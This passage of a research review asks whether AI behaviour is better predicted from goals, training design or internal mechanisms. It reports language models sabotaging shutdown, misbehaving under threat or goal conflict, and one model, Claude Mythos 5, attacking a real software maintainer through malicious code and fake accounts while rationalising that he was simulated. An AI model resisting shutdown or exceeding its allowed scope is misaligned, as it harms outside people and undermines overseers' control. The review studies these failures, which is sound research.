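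Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, and the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a curve. As these networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

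Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the blogger RobertM objected that their measure of incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by the word. A model that rarely fails can score as highly incoherent if its few failures are inconsistent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. In the code example, a model that passes the test in 9 attempts out of 10 has an error of only 0.1, but 90% of that error is variance. For a single test of this kind, incoherence equals the pass rate.

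RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. A co-author of the study replied, in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three main settings. However, those two were the experiment with small networks and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations. The evidence from language models doing ordinary tasks was mixed. The research team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing term and revised their blog post about the study, but they stood by the result on length.

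That result also has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answers to a question look plausible than a short chain can. The pattern could then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

The study measures how consistent a model's errors are, which is useful but doesn't establish whether the model has a goal. Consistent errors can have other causes. For example, GPT-4's habit of decoding "owl" as "own" would count as bias, but word frequency explains it better than any goal would. Varied answers don't rule out a goal either, since a flatterer will tell different people different things. The study does suggest that on long tasks we should expect any goal, right or wrong, to predict individual failures poorly. To predict behaviour from a goal, we also need to know the error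 rate, and a record of what the model practised in training may help us work out where that rate will be high.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. A goal can therefore be more reliable for predicting the typical result of 30 attempts than for predicting the result of the next one.

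### When a model does not act on what it knows

An agent that makes a poor choice may want the wrong thing, believe something false, or fail to act on sound goals and beliefs. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these three causes separately. They tested gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, in a grid world where it had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. The set-up follows *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which also varies the environment to see whether an agent still pursues its goal.

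Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs with probes, small classifiers that read off its internal activity where it is on the grid and whether it has the key. They estimated its values from its moves, by finding the values that made those moves most likely. Then they calculated how much worse its move was than the best one available:

belief–action gap = highest value, over all moves a′, of E[g(next state after a′)] − E[g(next state after a)]

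Here a is the move the model made, g is the inferred value of a state, and E is the average over the squares the model might think it is in. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model believes it is in a square where moving up leads to a state worth 1 and moving right to a state worth 0, and a 20% chance that it believes it is in a square where these values are swapped. Moving up is then worth 0.8 on average and moving right 0.2, so if the model moves right, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

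Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so reasoning brought its moves closer to its apparent beliefs and values. A more accurate representation of its position does not explain the change. On states left out of the probes' training, the probes identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards.

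The inferred values were a weak guide to behaviour. They predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Assuming that the model wanted to complete the task might have worked better. The move it favoured, checked at many points during its reasoning, was one of the best available 76.7% of the time. The figures are not directly comparable, because some squares have more than one best move, but they suggest that a goal taken from the instructions can be more useful than one inferred from behaviour.

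Some of the model's mistakes are hard to explain by any combination of goal and belief. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into it anyway. It also often changed its choice of move while reasoning, but only 2.1% of 682 such changes came with a change in whether its reports about the grid were correct. Its choice depended more on what it had just written. When the researchers added a sentence saying its second choice was correct, it usually switched, even though the grid and the task were the same.

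The study tested one small model on one map, and both the model's beliefs and its values are estimates. A better method might find values that predict its behaviour better. But the study shows why a system can still surprise us when we are right about its beliefs and values. Smolin and Wilder found that belief and action fit more closely in stronger models, though they tested single decisions with explicit instructions.

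### A direct contest

None of these measures shows whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a design-level explanation does. To find out, researchers would have to predict the same behaviour both ways and compare the results.

Researchers could start with a model whose training is fully documented and choose situations unlike any in that training. One forecaster would get a description of the training, including the data, the objectives and what was rewarded, but would not see the model's behaviour. Another would get transcripts of the model's past behaviour and write down the goals and beliefs they infer from them. A third would get both the description and the transcripts. Before the model is run in the chosen situations, each forecaster would assign a probability to each thing it might do. The researchers could score these forecasts with the same loss used in pretraining, which penalises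 confident mistakes heavily.

The forecasters should be equally skilled and have the same amount of time, which is easy to arrange if they are copies of one language model. Another forecaster should get the same transcripts but predict from them without mentioning goals. Otherwise, the goal-based forecast might win only because its forecaster had seen the transcripts. Enough of the situations must also be ones where the explanations predict different behaviour. If both predict that a model will help a stranded traveller find a train, the result cannot favour either.

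Nobody appears to have run this comparison. The closest study, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), compared 15 ways of predicting how 12 models would behave in nine sets of tests, which covered behaviours such as flattery, cheating and lying under pressure. It scored each method by the correlation between the predicted and actual rates of behaviour. A model's own description of what it would do barely predicted its behaviour, with a correlation of 0.04. Presenting the choice as a conflict between the model's stated values reached 0.09. The best method used only the average behaviour of the other models and reached 0.53.

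That result does not show that design-level explanation predicts better, because companies' similar training methods might also have given their models similar goals. Blandfort and Pawar tested neither a description of the training nor a goal inferred from behaviour. Their results are more useful for choosing situations in which to compare the two. Models found the same exam subjects hard, which left little for a theory of any one model to explain. They differed much more in when they broke a company's rules while acting as its agent, and the average of other models did not help predict when a given model would do so. A comparison would be most informative on behaviour of that sort.

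Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested only one of the two kinds of prediction. In *Alignment Forecasting*, they used a set of training examples to predict whether a model would become, for example, more deceptive or more sycophantic after training on them. Leading models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. A better system used one model to rate how strongly and broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour, then combined the ratings with how common each failure was and how prone the model being trained had been to it beforehand. Given one case where a failure emerged and one where it did not, this system rated the failure as more likely in the first case about 80% of the time. The paper tested the system on models and datasets it had not been fitted to, but measured behaviour only with multiple-choice questions.

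Even this forecast was only partly design-level, because the ratings depended in part on whether the data suggested a trait that the model would adopt. That is close to asking what sort of character the model would become. The forecasts may have worked because they combined the two kinds of explanation, but nobody has tested them without the judgement about traits.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) also makes predictions before training, and these can get the direction of a change right while misjudging its size. In one case it predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, but the rate after training was 63.4%. A keyword search of the data had found no sign of the behaviour.

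How the training or the goal is described can matter as much as which of the two is used. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow one value at a time and measured the effect on 65 others. Similarity between the values' written descriptions correlated with these effects at only 0.05, while similarity between the models' internal activity when applying the values correlated at 0.45. A comparison that told forecasters only that a model was trained "to be honest", or that it "wants to be honest", would therefore be unfair to both explanations.

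These studies used different models, tasks and scores, so comparing the 80% from training data with the 45.2% from inferred values can't show which method predicts better. A small experiment comparing the methods directly would need few resources. Researchers could train a few dozen CoinRun agents with the coin in different places, then give one forecaster the training levels, another some recordings of play, and a third both. Each forecaster would predict where each agent will go when the coin is behind it and the way to the end leads left.

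## Rival explanations of why models resist shutdown

Some language models will sabotage an attempt to shut them down if they are partway through a task. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials at the research group Palisade for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Several of the thirteen models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, resisted shutdown at least sometimes. The rates differed greatly between models and depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt told the model to allow the shutdown. Models obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials even when the prompt explicitly told them not to.

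### Three explanations and what they predict

In Palisade's original test, the model worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, it received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, so it could not both accept the shutdown and finish the problems.

One explanation is that the model wants to go on existing. Another is that training rewarded it for finishing tasks, so it tends to get around obstacles, including a shutdown. This is a design-level explanation, and under Mallen and Shlegeris's model we would expect this tendency wherever getting around obstacles earned more reward. Finally, the model may be trying to do what the user wants but be wrong about what that is, because the user asked for both the answers and the shutdown. This explanation is goal-based, like the first, but it attributes the resistance to a false belief rather than a bad goal.

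In their simplest forms, the three explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the test:

| Change to the test | Wants to survive | Tends to finish tasks | Misreads the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives shutdown clear priority | Still resists | May still resist, but less | Stops resisting |
| The shutdown comes after the task | Still resists | Stops resisting | Stops resisting |
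| The shutdown will also erase the model | Resists more | No change | No change |

The prediction in the middle of the top row is vague because training also rewards models for following instructions, and a general description of that training doesn't show which tendency will be stronger.

### Google DeepMind's test

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test, made all three changes, and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without advance notice of a shutdown, the model complied in 7% of runs. Compliance rose to 84% when the user's message said that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it, and to 100% when the message said that this instruction took precedence over all others. It stayed at 100% when the researchers added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one.

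Another version used the original wording, but the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini again complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in both this version and the one with clearer instructions.

The 7% figure makes Gemini look more resistant than it was. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so saving its work or submitting its answers early counted as a failure. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. Besides setting a priority, the clearest prompt told Gemini to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may have come from this instruction on how to comply.

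Still, these results are strong evidence against a powerful drive to survive. If such a drive made Gemini resist in 5% of runs, the probability of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. But if it made Gemini resist in only 0.1% of runs, the probability would be 37%. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that models may have a mild preference for survival and think this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

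The threat to erase the model is a good test of self-preservation only if the model believes it. Gemini often suspected a trick. In its reasoning, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of noncompliant runs without advance notice and 89% of those with it, though there were fewer noncompliant runs with notice.

A reader objected that the instructions had not been very ambiguous. If someone tells you to take a maths quiz and to let anyone who asks take your pen, you don't hide the pen. One of the investigators answered that the model's situation was more like an escape room. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, most players will assume that getting the key anyway is the puzzle. The reader's objection still seems fair if ambiguity is meant to be the whole explanation, because even if the model was unsure what the user wanted, something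 must have made it favour the maths over the shutdown. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance notice, its reasoning included a need to finish the task or at least save its progress.

### Where the two groups agree

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind's team tested Palisade's prompts and confirmed that they worked less well than its own prompts. But Palisade found that DeepMind's wording did not eliminate resistance in every model either.

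The two groups now agree that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, not from a general wish to survive. Palisade's researchers had never attributed it to such a wish. They are more cautious about drawing conclusions from a prompt that removes the behaviour, because a long enough search can probably find a prompt that removes almost any particular behaviour.

The misreading explanation has trouble with the models that interfered in up to 97% of trials, because an explicit instruction not to interfere is hard to misread. Those models may also have taken the instruction as part of a puzzle, or the explanation that fits Gemini may not fit them. None of the three explanations predicts that an instruction will work less well in the system prompt, a result that also surprised Schlatter and colleagues.

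### Whether finishing a task is already a goal

Other readers of the DeepMind investigation objected that finishing a task is itself a short-term goal. A model that avoids shutdown so that it can finish some maths problems is treating its survival as a means to an end. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that many different goals give an agent the same reasons to survive or gain power, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent is still running. On this view, the test showed the kind of reasoning that people worry about in more capable systems, and the clearer prompt showed only that current models give more weight to explicit instructions than to finishing the task.

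A defender of the investigation answered that it matters where the goal comes from. If a model takes its goals from the prompt, a developer can add a constraint that overrides them, such as always allowing a shutdown. That would not work on a model with a lasting goal of its own. The critic thought the difference mattered less, because a model that decided in each conversation that it should stay on would be about as dangerous as one that always wanted to. Developers also can't list in advance every harmful way a model might pursue a goal. Both expected that a general instruction to do what the user intends would not have stopped the resistance. The critic thought the prompt had to mention shutdown specifically, while the defender thought the model could not tell what the user intended in such a strange situation.

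Their disagreement is partly about what to call a goal, but some of it is testable. Suppose the deadline for submitting answers had passed, so resisting the shutdown could no longer help the model finish. A model that resists in order to finish should stop resisting, whereas one that has learned a habit of getting around obstacles might continue. Another reader suggested giving a model a goal through further training rather than in the prompt, and one of the investigators expected this to make resistance stronger.

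### Twelve factors in eleven scenarios

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) investigated, among other questions, whether models misbehave less when misbehaviour would achieve nothing. They tested 23 models in 11 scenarios at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and collected 628,653 samples. In one scenario, a model that sorted messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using it.

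They varied 12 factors. Six were "strategic", meaning that they affect whether misbehaving would make sense as a way to reach a goal:

- whether the prompt gave the model a goal
- whether the model's values conflicted with those of the humans
- whether the model faced replacement or restriction
- whether people would review its actions
- whether its reasoning was private
- whether misbehaving would work.

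The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and explicit instructions not to act against people's wishes. The researchers set every factor at random, independently of the rest, and estimated their effects with this formula:

odds of misbehaving = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b depends on the model and the scenario, and each c is the effect of one factor's setting. A setting that doubles the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2% and a 33% rate to 50%.

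To compare the two groups of factors, they measured how much the formula's fit to the data improved with the strategic factors alone (S), with the others alone (N) and with all twelve (T):

strategic share = (S − N + T) / 2T

For example, if S is 60, N is 50 and T is 100, the strategic share is 55%. The actual share averaged slightly over half and was between 30% and 70% for most models, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It is a share of what the twelve factors explained together, so it doesn't measure how accurately those factors predict a model's behaviour.

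Giving the model a goal or creating a conflict increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. Threats to the model had a less consistent effect. We would expect this if models mostly pursue goals they find in the prompt and are driven less by self-preservation.

However, some of what the study counted as misbehaviour was mild. Conflict had an especially large effect on the Claude 4.5 models in a scenario where a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase. Instead of sending it, the models often asked the user for clarification, which might be a sensible response to a tense situation.

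Whether misbehaving would work made little difference to how the models behaved. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to striking features of the story than to the consequences of their actions. If they are right, the behaviour is hard to explain as a means to any goal, including finishing a task. But they did not check whether the models understood that the action would fail. The scenarios mentioned this more subtly than they did the threats and conflicts, which sometimes took up several paragraphs.

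The first versions of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios produced almost no misbehaviour, so they revised them until some appeared. They warn that this can mislead. If someone rewrites a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves often, the rate may fall when the threat is removed simply because the wording was chosen for its high rate and almost any change would have lowered it. They reduced this problem by testing their revisions on random combinations of factors. The same problem could affect a shutdown test, but it is less of a concern for Palisade's, because its researchers say they found resistance in about the second set-up they tried.

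### Weighing a goal against a harm

In many such tests, a model can protect a goal only by doing something harmful. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tried to predict the choices of one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from how much it valued the goal and how bad it considered the harm.

The researchers first asked the model, for many pairs of goals, which goal would be worse to lose. They used the answers to score each goal's importance, and scored the severity of harms in the same way. The resulting rankings matched the model's answers for 99% of the goal pairs and 98% of the harm pairs.

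Next, they told the model that it could keep a certain goal only by doing a certain harm, and had it choose between two one-word answers. They measured its preference by the difference between the network's raw scores for the answers. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing harm, and a difference of −2 means about 12%. They then tried to predict this difference:

preference for harm ≈ a + b × importance of goal − c × severity of harm

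The formula explained more than half of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had not used to fit it. This is a success for goal-based prediction, because scores from simple comparisons helped to predict choices in new combinations. But the researchers supplied the goals, as in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, so the result is no evidence about which goals the model would have otherwise.

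Jaipersaud and Creager also tested the model in more realistic settings, including a simulated mailbox where it had to discover the conflict by reading emails. There they split the rate of harmful action in two:

rate of harmful action = share of runs with a decision × share of decisions that are harmful

Suppose a model acts harmfully in 5% of runs. It might reach a decision in every run and choose harm in 5% of them, or reach a decision in only 10% of runs and choose harm in half of those. In the simulated settings, the rates were low mostly because the model often neither took the harmful action nor refused it. Someone who read the low rate as reluctance to do harm could therefore greatly underestimate how often a model that was better at finding the relevant emails would act harmfully.

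The model also chose harm more often when it had to act through a software tool than when it answered in ordinary text. Adding a fictional story made it choose harm less often, but the order of the conflicts from least to most risky stayed mostly the same.

### An attack that the model called harmful

The difference between words and actions was much greater in a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to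 pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character in the test. This suggests a simple goal-based explanation, in which the model wanted to finish the task and would not have harmed a real person, but believed that nobody real was involved. If so, correcting that belief should stop the attack.

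Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the code, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four edits, when asked separately, the model said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

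Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not in the rest.

The simple goal-based explanation fails here because the model's actions stayed the same when its answers changed. Smolin and Wilder could predict a capable model's decisions well by asking it for a probability, but that method would have failed badly for Mythos 5. A goal-based explanation might still work if the model cared about finishing the task and obeying direct orders, and much less about harm. This would explain why facts about the maintainer had no effect while an order not to attack usually worked. It would also fit the shutdown tests, in which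 a clear order was enough to make Gemini comply. But it doesn't explain why the model kept giving bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad reason that Mythos 5 gave, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. It gave these reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability probably isn't the cause. The researchers describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning", probably directed at completing the task. On this account, the goal influences what the model believes while it is working, so we cannot use a belief it states in another setting to predict what it will do. One could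 test this account by changing the task so that the model could finish only if the maintainer were real. If its reasoning is motivated, it should then start giving bad reasons to believe that the maintainer is real.

A design-level explanation starts with how the model may have been trained. Developers reward a model for completing long, difficult tasks, and they also train it to answer questions about harm well. The good behaviour it learns from the questions may not fully carry over to the tasks. If so, we would expect a gap between its answers and its actions, mostly in long tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest something like this, and add that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion allows the task to continue. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they had no detailed information about the training.

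Anthropic has that information but has not confirmed the explanation. When it investigated a separate incident involving Mythos 5, it could not find a single root cause in training for the model's biased reasoning. It did find that such reasoning had become less common across its models over time, and it suspects newer training environments are responsible. Developers could test the explanation by training two copies of a model, penalizing only one for going out of scope to finish a task, and replaying the incident with both.

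Comparing released models is less conclusive. In 100 other simulated security tests, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would remain outside a test. The models' reasons for stopping may be a better guide. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. So we should expect Mythos 5 to attack more often when the obstacles are smaller.

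A mechanistic explanation would have to trace how the network processes the information that the maintainer is real. That information might never affect the computations that determine the next action, or it might affect them but be outweighed by something else. The model would continue the attack in either case, and its written reasoning may not show which happened.

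## What looking inside the network can settle

Claude Mythos 5 continued an attack even though, when asked separately, it said the attack would harm a real person. Its written reasoning may not reveal why it continued. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to answer such questions by studying the network's internal computations. They have better access to the network than a biologist has to a brain, since they can read every number in it, change any of them and run the same input again. But they can read every number without understanding what the numbers do together.

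### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

People use the word "mechanistic" loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses of it in this field. The narrowest technical use requires a claim about causes, while a broader one covers any exploration of a model's internals.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt a strict definition of mechanistic explanation. Such an explanation must describe the network itself rather than the product built around it, and refer to things that really exist in the network. It must also be falsifiable and trace the causal steps from input to output without gaps. They contrast this with "telic" explanation, which cites a purpose. By their standard, neither a design-level nor a goal-based explanation is mechanistic.

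Even an explanation that predicts the right outputs can misdescribe how a network produces them. Suppose one network decodes a cipher by shifting each letter, and another has memorized a table of encoded words. "It shifts each letter" predicts both networks' answers for every word in the table, but it is true only of the first network. It may therefore mispredict the second network's answer for a word that is not in the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

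Following the philosopher Harding, they also set three conditions for saying that activations represent something:

- **Information.** The activations vary with the thing, so a probe can read it from them.
- **Use.** The network does worse at its task if researchers remove this information.
- **Misrepresentation.** Researchers can make the network act as if the thing were present when it is not, by inserting activations from another input.

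Othello-GPT's internal board is a good example, since flipping a piece in it changed the predicted moves.

These conditions still depend partly on purpose. To apply the second, someone must say which task the information is supposed to help with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations at Marr's computational level, which includes asking what a computation is for. So mechanistic researchers still need causal-role functions, even if they leave out the model's goals and what training selected.

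### How a part earns the name "induction head"

The induction head is one of the best-understood parts of a language model, and researchers named it for what it does. For example, an article might mention an unfamiliar person called Zorvan Pell. When "Zorvan" appears again, an induction head finds the word that followed it earlier and makes the model more likely to predict "Pell".

An induction head is a kind of attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. In a simple network, the mechanism takes two layers. A head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, so when "Pell" follows "Zorvan", "Pell" carries the mark "Zorvan". The induction head, in the second layer, attends to a token whose mark matches the current token.

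*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how researchers find these heads. They give the model 1,000 common tokens followed by the same 1,000 again, and calculate

induction score = average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence

In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, for example, an induction head should attend from the second B to the first C. A head's attention across all the tokens available to it adds up to 1, so a perfect induction head would score 1, while one that spread its attention evenly would score less than 0.001. If the tokens are in an arbitrary order, the model cannot have memorized the sequence, so this is also a test on new inputs.

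A high score shows where a head attends but not whether the model relies on that head, which is the point of the title *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025). To test for reliance, researchers disable, or ablate, the heads and measure what the model can no longer do. Disabling almost anything might do some damage, so they also need a control. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compares ablating the highest-scoring heads with ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers. If performance drops only when the induction heads are ablated, the general importance of those layers cannot explain the drop.

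The original evidence came from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a study of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of the text to make better predictions. In small models with only attention layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of this ability. Ablation began to reduce in-context learning during a short period of training when the models' behaviour changed abruptly, and it continued to do so until training ended. The researchers considered the evidence only suggestive for models that also have other kinds of layers, as ordinary language models do.

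Later work shows that the function needs a precise description, because which heads are "for" in-context learning depends on which ability is meant. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which help a model work out what task a set of examples demonstrates. In all three models tested, ablating function-vector heads did more harm to learning a task from a few examples. But ablating induction heads harmed next-token prediction more as the text got longer, and in two of the models it eventually did more harm to prediction than ablating function-vector heads did.

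The evidence for the name is good because it comes from what the heads attend to, what happens without them and when they form. It also supports predictions about text that nobody has written yet. We don't need to add that a head wants to continue the sequence. It would continue it even if that made the model's answer worse, and nothing suggests that it would find another way to do so if researchers blocked this one.

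### Leftovers from earlier in training

A part may also have lost the function it once had. Naomi Saphra argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who study only finished networks risk inventing purposes for such parts. Europeans once believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being a gracious host, until they understood how cuckoos evolved and saw that the bird was being tricked. Saphra suggested that some features of a network might be like the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. Others might be side effects that never had a function, like the spandrels of St Mark's.

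Language models are likely to contain leftovers because they change so much during training. At first, they behave much like simple programs that predict each word from the few words before it, and they pick up more complex linguistic patterns later. Something that helped early in training could still be there at the end.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes an experiment in which part of a network lost a function in this way. The researchers took saved versions of a small network from throughout its training and cut the direct connection between its first-layer heads and its output. Before the abrupt change, this made the network's predictions worse. By the end of training, when induction heads had formed and the loss had fallen to zero, it made no difference. The first-layer heads still supplied the marks that induction heads depend on, but their direct contribution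 to the output no longer mattered. Someone who studied only the finished network could find that connection and waste a lot of time trying to work out what it was for.

In this case, ablating the finished network would have been enough to show that the connection was idle. Saphra's argument is stronger where ablation is hard to interpret. Disabling a part puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, so the network may behave erratically even if it does not normally rely on that part. If the part and the ability appear at the same time in training, their timing is some independent evidence that they are linked.

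However, two things can appear together by coincidence, and Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers intervened by forcing a second-layer head to attend like an induction head throughout training. The network then learned quickly and smoothly, without the usual delay, which suggests that the delay had been due to the time such a head took to form.

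Saphra's own example was about whole networks. Colleagues had trained text classifiers repeatedly and found that the resulting networks fell into clusters that generalized differently. Those in the worse cluster might only have been learning slowly, in which case more training would have fixed them. Earlier versions of the networks showed that those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it over time, although some others moved from the worse cluster to the better one. The finished networks alone could not have shown whether longer training was worthwhile.

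### Looking for a goal in an agent on a grid

An induction head does one small job, while a goal is supposed to explain what a whole system does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, published in February 2026, examines whether an agent's goal-directed behaviour has a counterpart inside the network. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, which Okcu and colleagues also tested. It was given a whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square in as few moves as possible. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

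The agent usually moved well, though less so on large grids and in mazes. The researchers then mirrored each grid, rotated it, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. These changes leave the task equally difficult, and none of them significantly changed the agent's average performance. This is consistent with an agent heading for the goal. But average performance might not reveal a slight preference for, say, going right, because that preference would help on some grids and hurt on others. Comparing individual moves on each original grid and its altered version would be a stricter test.

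The goal predicted the agent's behaviour less well when the researchers added a distraction. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key, which it did every time. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves were towards the key. In another set, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key. The agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

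An agent that only wants to reach the goal quickly has no reason to collect a useless key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. This design-level explanation resembles the one for the game-playing agents that collected more keys than they could use. But the prompt also explained at length how to use keys and doors, so the attraction might have come from the prompt. Deleting those instructions for the grids that have no door would test this.

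Knowing the goal was even less useful for predicting the agent's moves when the agent could see only the squares it had been near. It ran into walls, retraced its steps for no reason and headed for dead ends it already knew about. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. Someone who knew only the models' goal would have expected them to avoid those dead ends. The researchers suspect that training on subjects such as maths and coding had not prepared the models for exploring a maze.

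### Reading the agent's map

The researchers also trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. Before the agent started reasoning, the best kind of probe was correct about 70% to 76% of the time, depending on grid size. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was much less reliable about walls. After the agent had reasoned, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, which may be because the model was by then representing its next move rather than the layout.

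If the agent acts on this internal map, its moves should make sense on the map even when the map is wrong. The researchers worked out the best moves on the true grid and on the map, and compared both with what the agent did:

| Type of grid | Moves that were best on the true grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |
| No walls | 100% | 94.6% |
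| Maze without loops | 66.6% | 65.8% |

Across the five sizes, 82.5% of the agent's moves were best on the map and about 87% were best on the true grid. So the true grid was a better predictor of the agent's next move than what the probe had found in the network.

The map was more useful for explaining mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the map, which suggests that the agent may often have been heading for the goal with a mistaken idea of where things were. But where there are few walls, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so even an inaccurate map would make many mistakes look sensible by chance. A comparison with randomly distorted maps would show how much of the 57.9% is due to chance. The researchers also allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal. The map then fitted more moves than the true grid did,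 but every extra position also gives a move another way to count as right.

Another decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves from its activations. Before the agent reasoned, the decoder predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing (0.25⁵). This is evidence that the network contains some information about moves beyond the next one. After the agent reasoned, the decoder's accuracy rose from 41.5% to 66.5% for the next move but fell for sequences of five or more.

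None of this shows that the agent uses the map. To test whether it does, the researchers took pairs of grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. They copied activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. If those activations determine the move, the move should change. Patching one layer at a time never changed it in 456 attempts, even where the probes had read the map. Patching every layer at once did change it, but that replaces so much of the network's activity that it shows little about which part matters.

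By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions, the map contains information, but the experiment did not establish that the network uses it in the form the probes found. The information that guides the agent may be spread across many layers. If so, failing to find a state that represents the goal in any one place would not show that the agent had no goal.

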